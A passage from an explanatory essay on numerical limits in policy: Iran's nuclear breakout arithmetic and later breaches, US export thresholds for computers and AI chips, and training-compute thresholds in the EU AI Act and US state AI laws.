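| 5,060 | None | 14 months |
| 5,060 | 300 kg | 12 months |
| 5,060 | 1,100 kg or more | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 300 kg | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 1,100 kg or more | 2.6 months |

The last row is close to Iran's position before the agreement, when the country was running about 10,000 centrifuges and had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium.

Negotiators could trade one limit against another because they all fed into the same estimate of warning time. An extra 100 kilograms of uranium gas saves about 315 SWU of enrichment work, which is what 350 centrifuges do in a year. The Americans had wanted far fewer centrifuges but accepted more as Iran agreed to give up nearly all its enriched uranium, most of which it shipped to Russia. Iran's leaders had promised at home not to dismantle the programme, and they could cite the thousands of centrifuges still working as evidence that they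 hadn't. The enrichment cap of 3.67 per cent was harder to trade, because with 126 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, the same 5,060 centrifuges would need only about six weeks to produce enough material for a bomb.

The one-year estimate assumed that a bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235. With Cochran's figure of 16 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, the calculation gives about six months. The estimate also left out thousands of centrifuges that Iran had put into monitored storage and could have started to reinstall. But it covered only the time needed to produce the uranium, and Iran would have needed more time to make a working weapon.

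The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its known plants. Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, calculated that a hidden plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year might occupy only about 500 square metres. To guard against hidden plants, the agreement had inspectors monitor uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. This monitoring would have continued after the limit on centrifuges ended, but the breakout time would have shrunk. Barack Obama acknowledged in 2015 that it could fall almost to zero by about the agreement's thirteenth year, as Iran brought in better centrifuges.

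### How Iran crossed the limits

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year. In May 2019 its president, Hassan Rouhani, gave the remaining parties 60 days to protect Iran's oil and banking trade, and said that Iran would otherwise reduce its compliance in stages.

| Date | What Iran did | What the agreement allowed |
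|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Stockpile reached about 205 kg of uranium | 202.8 kg |
| July 2019 | Enriched to about 4.5% | 3.67% |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research | Small numbers of advanced machines |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment there for 15 years |
| January 2020 | Renounced any limit on the number of centrifuges | 5,060 enriching |
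| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% | 3.67% |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% | 3.67% |

Iran's steps beyond the agreed limits in 2019 look like controlled signals. Iran announced them in advance, spaced them about two months apart and let inspectors confirm them. It said it would reverse them if it received the promised economic benefits. The first excess was about two kilograms of uranium, or 1 per cent over the ceiling. That amount has no military value, and it could serve as a signal only because the ceiling was exact and both sides accepted the inspectors' measurements.

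Iran never went back below the limits, and each new level became the starting point for the next. Some of the steps that attracted attention, such as raising enrichment from 3.67 to 4.5 per cent, changed little. The stockpile mattered more. By February 2020 the International Atomic Energy Agency counted about 1,020 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough to cut breakout time to roughly five months even if Iran added no centrifuges.

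The idea of a ladder fits Iran's enrichment better from 2021. Iran went to 20 per cent after the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, and to 60 per cent within days of sabotage at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. Both moves were plainly retaliation and therefore signals, but they also completed almost all the remaining work towards weapons-grade uranium. Iran's stock at 60 per cent reached 43 kilograms in May 2022, just over one significant quantity if enriched further, and 182 kilograms by late 2024. In 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that breakout time had fallen from about twelve months to about twelve days.

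Iran observed the numerical limits until well after the United States had stopped keeping its side of the agreement, so it would be unfair to blame the limits for the breach, but they probably shaped how it unfolded. Because the distance to the next level was known, Iran could increase the pressure gradually, and Western governments could find a reason at each stage to keep negotiating. A vaguer obligation might have collapsed sooner, or left more doubt about whether Iran had broken it.

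### The end of the agreement and of inspections

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing the enrichment plants. Britain, France and Germany then used the agreement's procedures to bring back United Nations sanctions that September. In October Iran declared that the agreement's limits no longer applied. The United States and Israel began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026.

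Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In autumn 2026 they saw only the Bushehr power station, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In September the International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the council in October that he had seen no repair work at the damaged plants, according to Fakti.bg's *IAEA: Iran not restoring destroyed nuclear sites*. He added that observing the plants from outside was no substitute for inspecting them in person.

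In its report of 13 November, the agency said it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. At 42 kilograms for each significant quantity, the 60 per cent uranium alone would be enough for ten. Iran has also never let inspectors into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

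Nobody outside Iran can now reliably estimate its breakout time. The calculation requires the size of the stockpile and the number of working centrifuges, and inspectors can verify neither. They lost track of centrifuge manufacturing in February 2021. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers it credible that Iran has since hidden one or more groups of advanced machines. If the 60 per cent uranium is intact and accessible, even a small hidden plant could enrich it to weapons grade, because one significant quantity needs only about 126 more separative work units (SWU).

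No new limits are close. Iran's security chief repeated in November that the country's enriched uranium would not leave Iran, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 1 December a Qatari official said mediators were still trying to revive talks between Washington and Tehran. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes shipping through the Strait of Hormuz as the main dispute.

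## Export limits on computers and AI chips as the technology improves

A limit on computer speed soon becomes outdated, unlike one based on the work needed to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium, which does not change from one decade to the next. If ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, a limit set at ten times their speed will cover ordinary machines within about five years. Officials must then either license goods that anyone can buy in a shop or raise the limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, lists seven revisions of the American limit on computer exports between 1993 and January 2002. Together they raised the limit nearly a thousandfold, which is equivalent to doubling it about every ten months, faster than chips were improving.

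### From 195 to 190,000

The export limits on computers used a measure called MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated it from a computer's design, so it could differ considerably from the machine's speed on a real program.

In 1991 the United States defined a supercomputer as a machine above 195 MTOPS, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1991). Other computers needed an export licence at a far lower level, which HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) puts at 12.5 MTOPS, about the power of a $1,000 home computer. Manufacturers warned that they would soon ship tens of thousands of new machines and overwhelm the Commerce Department with licence applications. After they had lobbied for six weeks, Bill Clinton's administration raised the licence limit to 194 MTOPS in September 1993 and announced 2,000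 MTOPS as the new definition of a supercomputer, exactly the two figures the industry had requested.

The United States also had to negotiate export limits with its allies. Since 1949 it had coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee, CoCom, whose 17 members decided unanimously what to restrict, according to the Heritage Foundation. For supercomputers it had a separate accord with Japan, the other main producer. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that Japan objected to the new figure of 2,000 and would accept only 1,500.

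CoCom dissolved in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Its members, including Russia, set by consensus a list of goods and the performance levels at which controls apply. Each government decides for itself what to license, and none can block another's sale.

The American limit for countries such as China and Russia changed as follows:

| Announced or in force | Licence needed above |
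|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| December 1993 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers, 12,500 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Officials based the 1996 figures on a Stanford University study's prediction that by 1997 machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be too common worldwide to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for this prediction in the study. It also found that subsidiaries of American companies, which had to follow American rules, dominated the market abroad, and that China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers without restrictions. If so, the United States was partly creating the availability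 it cited as its reason for raising the limit.

The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. Meanwhile, 17 American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary paid a fine of $8.5 million.

### What each increase required

In November 1997, Congress slowed the process with a law requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia. Other departments had ten days to object. To raise the notification level, the president had to report to Congress and then wait six months, which Congress later cut to 60 days. The report had to cover foreign availability, all military uses of the computers that would no longer require notification, and the effect on American security.

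A new notification level could be out of date before its waiting period ended. In August 2000 the licence limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but the notification level did not follow until 28 February 2001, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers*. By then Clinton had announced the next limit, 85,000 MTOPS.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains how officials chose the 28,000-MTOPS limit. Manufacturers expected to sell a 26,000-MTOPS machine widely in early 2001, so officials set the limit slightly above it. GAO counted 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report to Congress had mentioned only 22 of them.

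Cheaper computers had not made those applications less dangerous. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an anecdote that American engineers designed the F-22, then the country's most advanced fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By August 2000, a single mass-market processor was rated at three or four times that. Raising the limit as mass-market computers became faster could preserve an American lead in computing, but rivals could then do the calculations that the original limit had prevented.

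### Clusters and a new formula

GAO also objected to the metric because the MTOPS rating depended almost entirely on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast data moved between the processor, its memory and other machines. The limit applied to single computers, but builders had already linked ordinary ones into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times what an exporter could sell without a licence.

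Some officials doubted that clusters made the limit useless. Officials at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single fast computer. GAO used similar reasoning in 2002, when it complained that the new limit of 190,000 would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build. This complaint is hard to reconcile with GAO's earlier report, because if clusters had already defeated the limit by 2000, raising it in 2002 would have made little difference.

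The forecast behind the 190,000 limit was wrong. The president's report named ten companies that would sell machines of about that speed by early 2002, but when GAO contacted them, it found that only one was making such a machine in May. The United States had also acted without the consensus of the Wassenaar members, and State Department officials feared that this would make later agreements harder to reach.

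In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, wanted to separate specialised supercomputers from clusters of ordinary parts, according to its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new formula counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind that scientific work needs. It multiplies the speed by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors.

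The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion operations per second. Because of the weighting, a vector machine reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and other machines at 2.5 trillion. Officials chose the value partly because Chinese builders already had clusters on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The United States proposed the limit to the Wassenaar members in April 2005, and they agreed in December. It took effect on 24 April 2006, after a report to Congress in February.

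In the same rule, a separate American control aimed at terrorism had an unrevised threshold of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of the Intel 386, a processor from 1985. The bureau converted this to 0.00001 weighted teraflops, the new unit.

### The 4,800 line

In October 2022 the United States limited exports of chips for training AI, without waiting for the other Wassenaar members. Under the first version of the rule, exporters needed a licence to sell China any chip that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

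The processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the length gives a similar score for both. If the scores differ, the highest counts. Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

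The A100 also exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The regulators had therefore set one threshold just below the A100's specifications and the other exactly at them. A chip was exempt if it fell below either threshold, and slowing its data exchange hurt performance less than slowing its processing. Nvidia's H100 was about three times as fast as the A100. For China, the company made the H800, which kept the H100's processing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Training a large model means spreading the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the slower links were a handicap, but programmers could hide part of the delay by having the chips calculate while they waited for data.

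The regulators closed this route in October 2023. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that they dropped the data-exchange test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Mondaq, the strictest category now covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily describes a second category for weaker chips, which starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

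The density test targets buyers who combine many small chips, a practice that had made the MTOPS limits ineffective. If a manufacturer split the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, but a density of 19.4, more than three times the permitted figure. Only pieces with a TPP below 1,600, about a tenth of an H100's, would avoid both limits. A designer can lower the density by spreading the same processing over more silicon, but that makes the chip more expensive.

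| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | TPP | Density | Data exchange (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 32 points below the second category's threshold of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 limit for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. Because the rule no longer limited data exchange, the H20 has the full 900 gigabytes per second. Its memory is also faster than the standard H100's, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed matters little for TPP but a great deal for running a finished language model, because the chip has to read much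 of the model from memory for each new piece of text. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for serving users. This is another example of channelling, in this case into memory speed, which the 2023 rule did not limit.

### Quotas, the H20 and the H200

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration used TPP to set national quotas for AI chips. Eighteen allies would have had no national limit. Most other countries could each have bought 790 million TPP of chips through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with separate allowances for approved companies and small orders. Because a quota counts everything a country buys, it deals more directly than a density test with buyers who combine many small chips. By imposing the quotas, Washington also showed many friendly governments how little it trusted them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced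 that it would withdraw the rule.

The government changed its policy on the H20 three times that year without altering a published threshold. In April it told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence after all, citing its memory and data-exchange speeds. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The April decision showed that a company cannot rely on a published threshold to protect a product designed to meet it.

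In December Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory. Its TPP is 15,832, nearly seven times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips with a TPP above 4,800 still need a licence. But for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, the bureau now considers applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

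*BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre contractor Introl, gives the H200's bandwidth as 4,800 gigabytes per second. The other main beneficiary, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. As with the 26,000-MTOPS computer in 2000, officials had set the limit just above a product they wanted to let through. They also guarded against new chips designed to the limit. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) notes that the policy covers only chips that were on sale in the United States by 13 January 2026.

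Exporters must meet further conditions:

- An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment.
- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers.
- Total sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of total sales of the same chip to American users.

The 50 per cent cap is a ratio limit, like the 5:3 ratio for battleships, except that it applies to sales of one product and China never agreed to it. The bureau explains the cap in numbers of chips, while the rule sets it in TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single model. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. As those customers move on to newer chips, they buy fewer H200s and the ceiling stops rising.

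CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the H200 and the MI325X are the only chips covered by both the new policy and a 25 per cent tariff that Trump imposed alongside it. The government thus takes a share of the sales it permits. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, defended the new policy by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". Clinton's officials had argued much the same, but on the grounds that fast computers had become too common to control. That reason does not apply to the H200, which needs advanced factories and memory that few companies can supply. The change makes more sense as a judgement that Nvidia's newer chips had put American buyers far enough ahead.

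In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200 chips for Chinese customers. The company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports.

### Did the limits hold China back?

The best evidence that chip controls slowed China comes from Chinese companies that could not get enough chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. Domestic supply was also small. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would be able to make at most 200,000 of them that year.

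Huawei's low output is weak evidence of the 4,800 line's effect, however, because other restrictions also limited Chinese production. The United States and its allies restrict the machines that make advanced chips, and from December 2024 the United States restricted the fast memory that goes into them. Without those measures, a ban on Nvidia's best products might have let Huawei take over the market. The line was probably most effective in combination with them, since Chinese buyers could neither import the best chips nor make enough of their own.

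DeepSeek is also the main example that critics of the controls cite. In December 2024 it reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time. DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication and wrote low-level code to work around the slow links. H800s were legal to export until the stricter 2023 rule, so V3 is poor evidence against that rule. It mainly shows that the 2022 data-exchange test was a weak proxy.

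In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, while local competitors had gained customers and become more determined to improve. Huang has an interest in selling more chips, and China had been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022. But the controls did give Huawei a guaranteed home market, which helps a manufacturer that is still behind.

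Events after the H20's return partly support him. Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million, which the company blamed on politics and stronger competition in China. American officials could restore permission to export within weeks, but Chinese buyers had already seen it withdrawn once, and their government had its own reasons for wanting them to buy domestic chips.

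## Training compute as a trigger in AI law

The American chip rules restrict how many operations a chip can perform each second. Laws on AI developers instead set thresholds for the total number of operations that go into training one model, whatever chips the developer uses. Every such threshold now in force is a trigger or a cut-off in a definition, and none is a ban on training.

### Estimating the total

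A language model consists mainly of parameters, the internal settings that the developer adjusts during training. The training text comes in tokens, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four operations more. Training compute is therefore roughly

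C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Two models that Meta released in 2024 fall on either side of 10^25. One has 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24. The other has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Estimated compute |
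|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. An outsider who put all 671 billion into the formula for training compute would get 6 × 10^25 operations and place the model above the European threshold. The correct figure, based on 37 billion parameters, is about a third of the threshold.

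Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, then correcting for the time the chips spend waiting. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for its 405-billion-parameter model. At the H100's full advertised speed, that would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations, almost three times the figure from the formula and above the threshold used in American law. The chips worked at about a third of that speed. The European Commission accepts any method that a developer believes to be accurate within 30 per cent. That is good accuracy by the standards of the old seismic estimates, and an error of that size matters only for models close to a threshold.

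Deciding which operations to count toward a compute threshold is difficult. After pretraining, the long first stage, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which they adjust the model according to how well it solves problems. They may also use one model to write training text for another. The European AI Act counts everything meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) and generating training text. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company that reports only its pretraining total is counting more narrowly than either law does.

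### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government if they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and the results of their safety tests. The order gave no reasons for the threshold, which was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, then probably the largest, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations.

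The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. These models are much smaller than general ones, so one threshold could not cover both. The order also covered any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s, which at full speed could reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finished it. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Biden administration's last chip rule, which set national quotas, would also have required a licence to export the parameters of unpublished models above 10^26 operations, but it was withdrawn too.

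European legislators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023, near the end of their negotiations over the AI Act. The Commission said this would cover the most advanced models of the time, namely GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The leading companies had therefore already crossed the European threshold, whereas the American one was set above existing models so that only the next generation would cross it.

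Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of the whole market or society. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer may argue that its model is less dangerous than its training compute would suggest, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its test results and whether it has 10,000 business users. In 2023 the threshold covered one or two models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, and it covered most serious developers.

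### Small models and modified ones

The AI Act also places lighter duties on the developer of any "general-purpose" model, who must keep technical documentation, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act defines "general-purpose" without a number, but the Commission added an indicative threshold in guidelines of July 2025. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. All five models in the table exceed this threshold, the smallest by a factor of seven. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather does not qualify, however much compute its training used.

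Many companies build on models that others trained, so the Commission's guidelines set out when such a company becomes responsible for the result. A company that modifies a model becomes its provider, with duties covering the modification, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 operations. For the 405-billion-parameter model, it is about 1.3 × 10^25, which exceeds the amount at which a model trained from scratch is presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission acknowledged that few modifiers would reach the threshold for now.

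A threshold set as a fraction of the original model's training compute scales with that model, so thousands of small firms do not become regulated developers by making routine adjustments to a large one. But it measures how much compute a change uses, and a small amount can change a model a great deal. Researchers have removed the safety training from published models with a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below one-third. Such a change may matter more than training on another trillion tokens of ordinary text.

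### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adopted the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's revoked executive order. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a model above the threshold is a "frontier model", and anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a "frontier developer", so the duties can begin before training ends. Every frontier developer must publish a report on its models, protect whistleblowers and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours where lives are at risk. Developers whose revenue also exceeds a set threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

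In September 2024, a year before he signed SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but also required that a model cost more than a set amount. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. That argument also applies to SB 53. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, so a badly placed threshold does less harm to the companies above it, but these lighter duties don't help people at risk from a model below it.

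New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also began with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered smaller models derived from a frontier model, if deriving them cost more than a set amount. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois has followed with a law of its own. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three as laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

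### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The law firm Cravath (2026) explains that regulators used the number of calculations in training to approximate how advanced a model is, meaning the range of tasks it can handle. This works rather well when the training method stays the same. Larger models trained on more text have predicted text better, by amounts researchers could forecast, and models that predict text better have usually handled a wider range of tasks.

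Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that a regulator needs a measure that can be taken cheaply and that a developer knows before training ends, while a government can still ask for precautions. Test scores are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. Outsiders can also check compute, at least in principle, because a large run needs thousands of chips whose owner, often a cloud company, keeps records. And because compute is expensive, a threshold does not affect students and small laboratories. Heim and Koessler propose compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not as a precise measure of danger, and they advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

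Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is weak and keeps changing, so a fixed threshold will soon cover the wrong models. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later, although Falcon took five times as much compute by the formula above. Better data explains much of the difference, and the formula doesn't account for data quality. She also objects that governments adopted 10^25 and 10^26 without publishing evidence that anything changes at those levels.

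These two positions differ less than they seem to. Hooker's examples show that training compute is a poor way to rank models from different years or models built with different methods. A filter can still work despite many such ranking errors, provided that the really dangerous models are above the threshold. The errors then create some unnecessary paperwork for companies with old, inefficient models. But if dangerous models can fall below the threshold, the filter fails at its only task. In 2024 this worry was mostly hypothetical, because the most capable models were also the ones trained with the most compute.

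In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues advised California to combine compute with a model's performance on tests, the number of its commercial users and the level of risk, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The legislature kept compute and added only revenue, probably because a company can work out its compute and look up its revenue, whereas a law based on test performance would have to name the tests.

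### Staying under the line

A capable model can have a low training compute count for several reasons besides general improvements in methods. The best known is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose a model that uses 400 billion parameters per token generates 5 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter, and a model with 20 billion parameters then trains on them. Generating the tokens takes 4 × 10^24 operations, and training on them takes 6 × 10^23. Even under the European rule, which counts both, the small model's total is 4.6 × 10^24, less than half the threshold of 10^25. Training the large model may have taken 10^26 operations or more, but none of those count toward the small model's total. New York's legislators included derived models in the first version of their bill to address this gap.

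Developers also build on published models, in which case they do only the added training themselves. Under the European one-third rule, that training often brings no duties. California's wording is more ambiguous because its count includes both the original training run and the compute a developer later applies to "a preceding foundation model". A lawyer could read this as covering a company that fine-tunes another firm's very large model, or only companies that build on their own models.

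Training compute also excludes the computation used to run the model after training. Since 2024 developers have improved results by letting models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to write 100,000. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one could not, but the model's training compute stays at 6.3 × 10^24. Neither the EU's threshold nor California's counts these operations. Including them would be hard because the total is meant to be known before release, and the user often decides how long the model works.

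The shift to distillation and long reasoning resembles the channelling that produced the 10,000-ton cruisers, but companies had different motives. They distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they adopted long reasoning because it worked. The duties above 10^26 operations cost very little compared with a training run of that size, so few companies would have accepted a weaker model to avoid them. If governments ever impose expensive duties above the threshold, companies that want to stay below it will be able to use these same techniques.

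### Anthropic's disclosure

In early December 2026, the AI company Anthropic said it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to a short report by the Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社, *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流*, 2026). The report gave no figures for individual models.

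If Anthropic was counting compute as California does, most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, since that takes only one model above the threshold and "most" suggests there was at least one. But the duty to publish a report before release and the rules on incidents apply to frontier models, so Anthropic would be publishing safety reports for the others voluntarily. The European threshold of 10^25 is less affected, because a model can be well below 10^26 and still exceed it, as a leading model of 2026 probably does.

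The claim is plausible. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it had moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim. If the company counted only pretraining, it left out reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of training, and some of its models may exceed the threshold. Heim and Koessler are right that a government could check such a figure against chip records. At present no American government does, and companies seldom publish the parameter and token counts that anyone else would need to use the formula.

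The statement came out of a wider discussion between Anthropic and OpenAI about how to slow, or "pace", the development of the most capable models. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested basing common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies would each promise not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing its loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

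A better training method lowers a model's loss for the same number of operations, so loss reflects progress that a compute count does not. A compute count includes reinforcement learning, which loss leaves out, but it measures only how much was done, not what the model learned.

### The argument over 10^25

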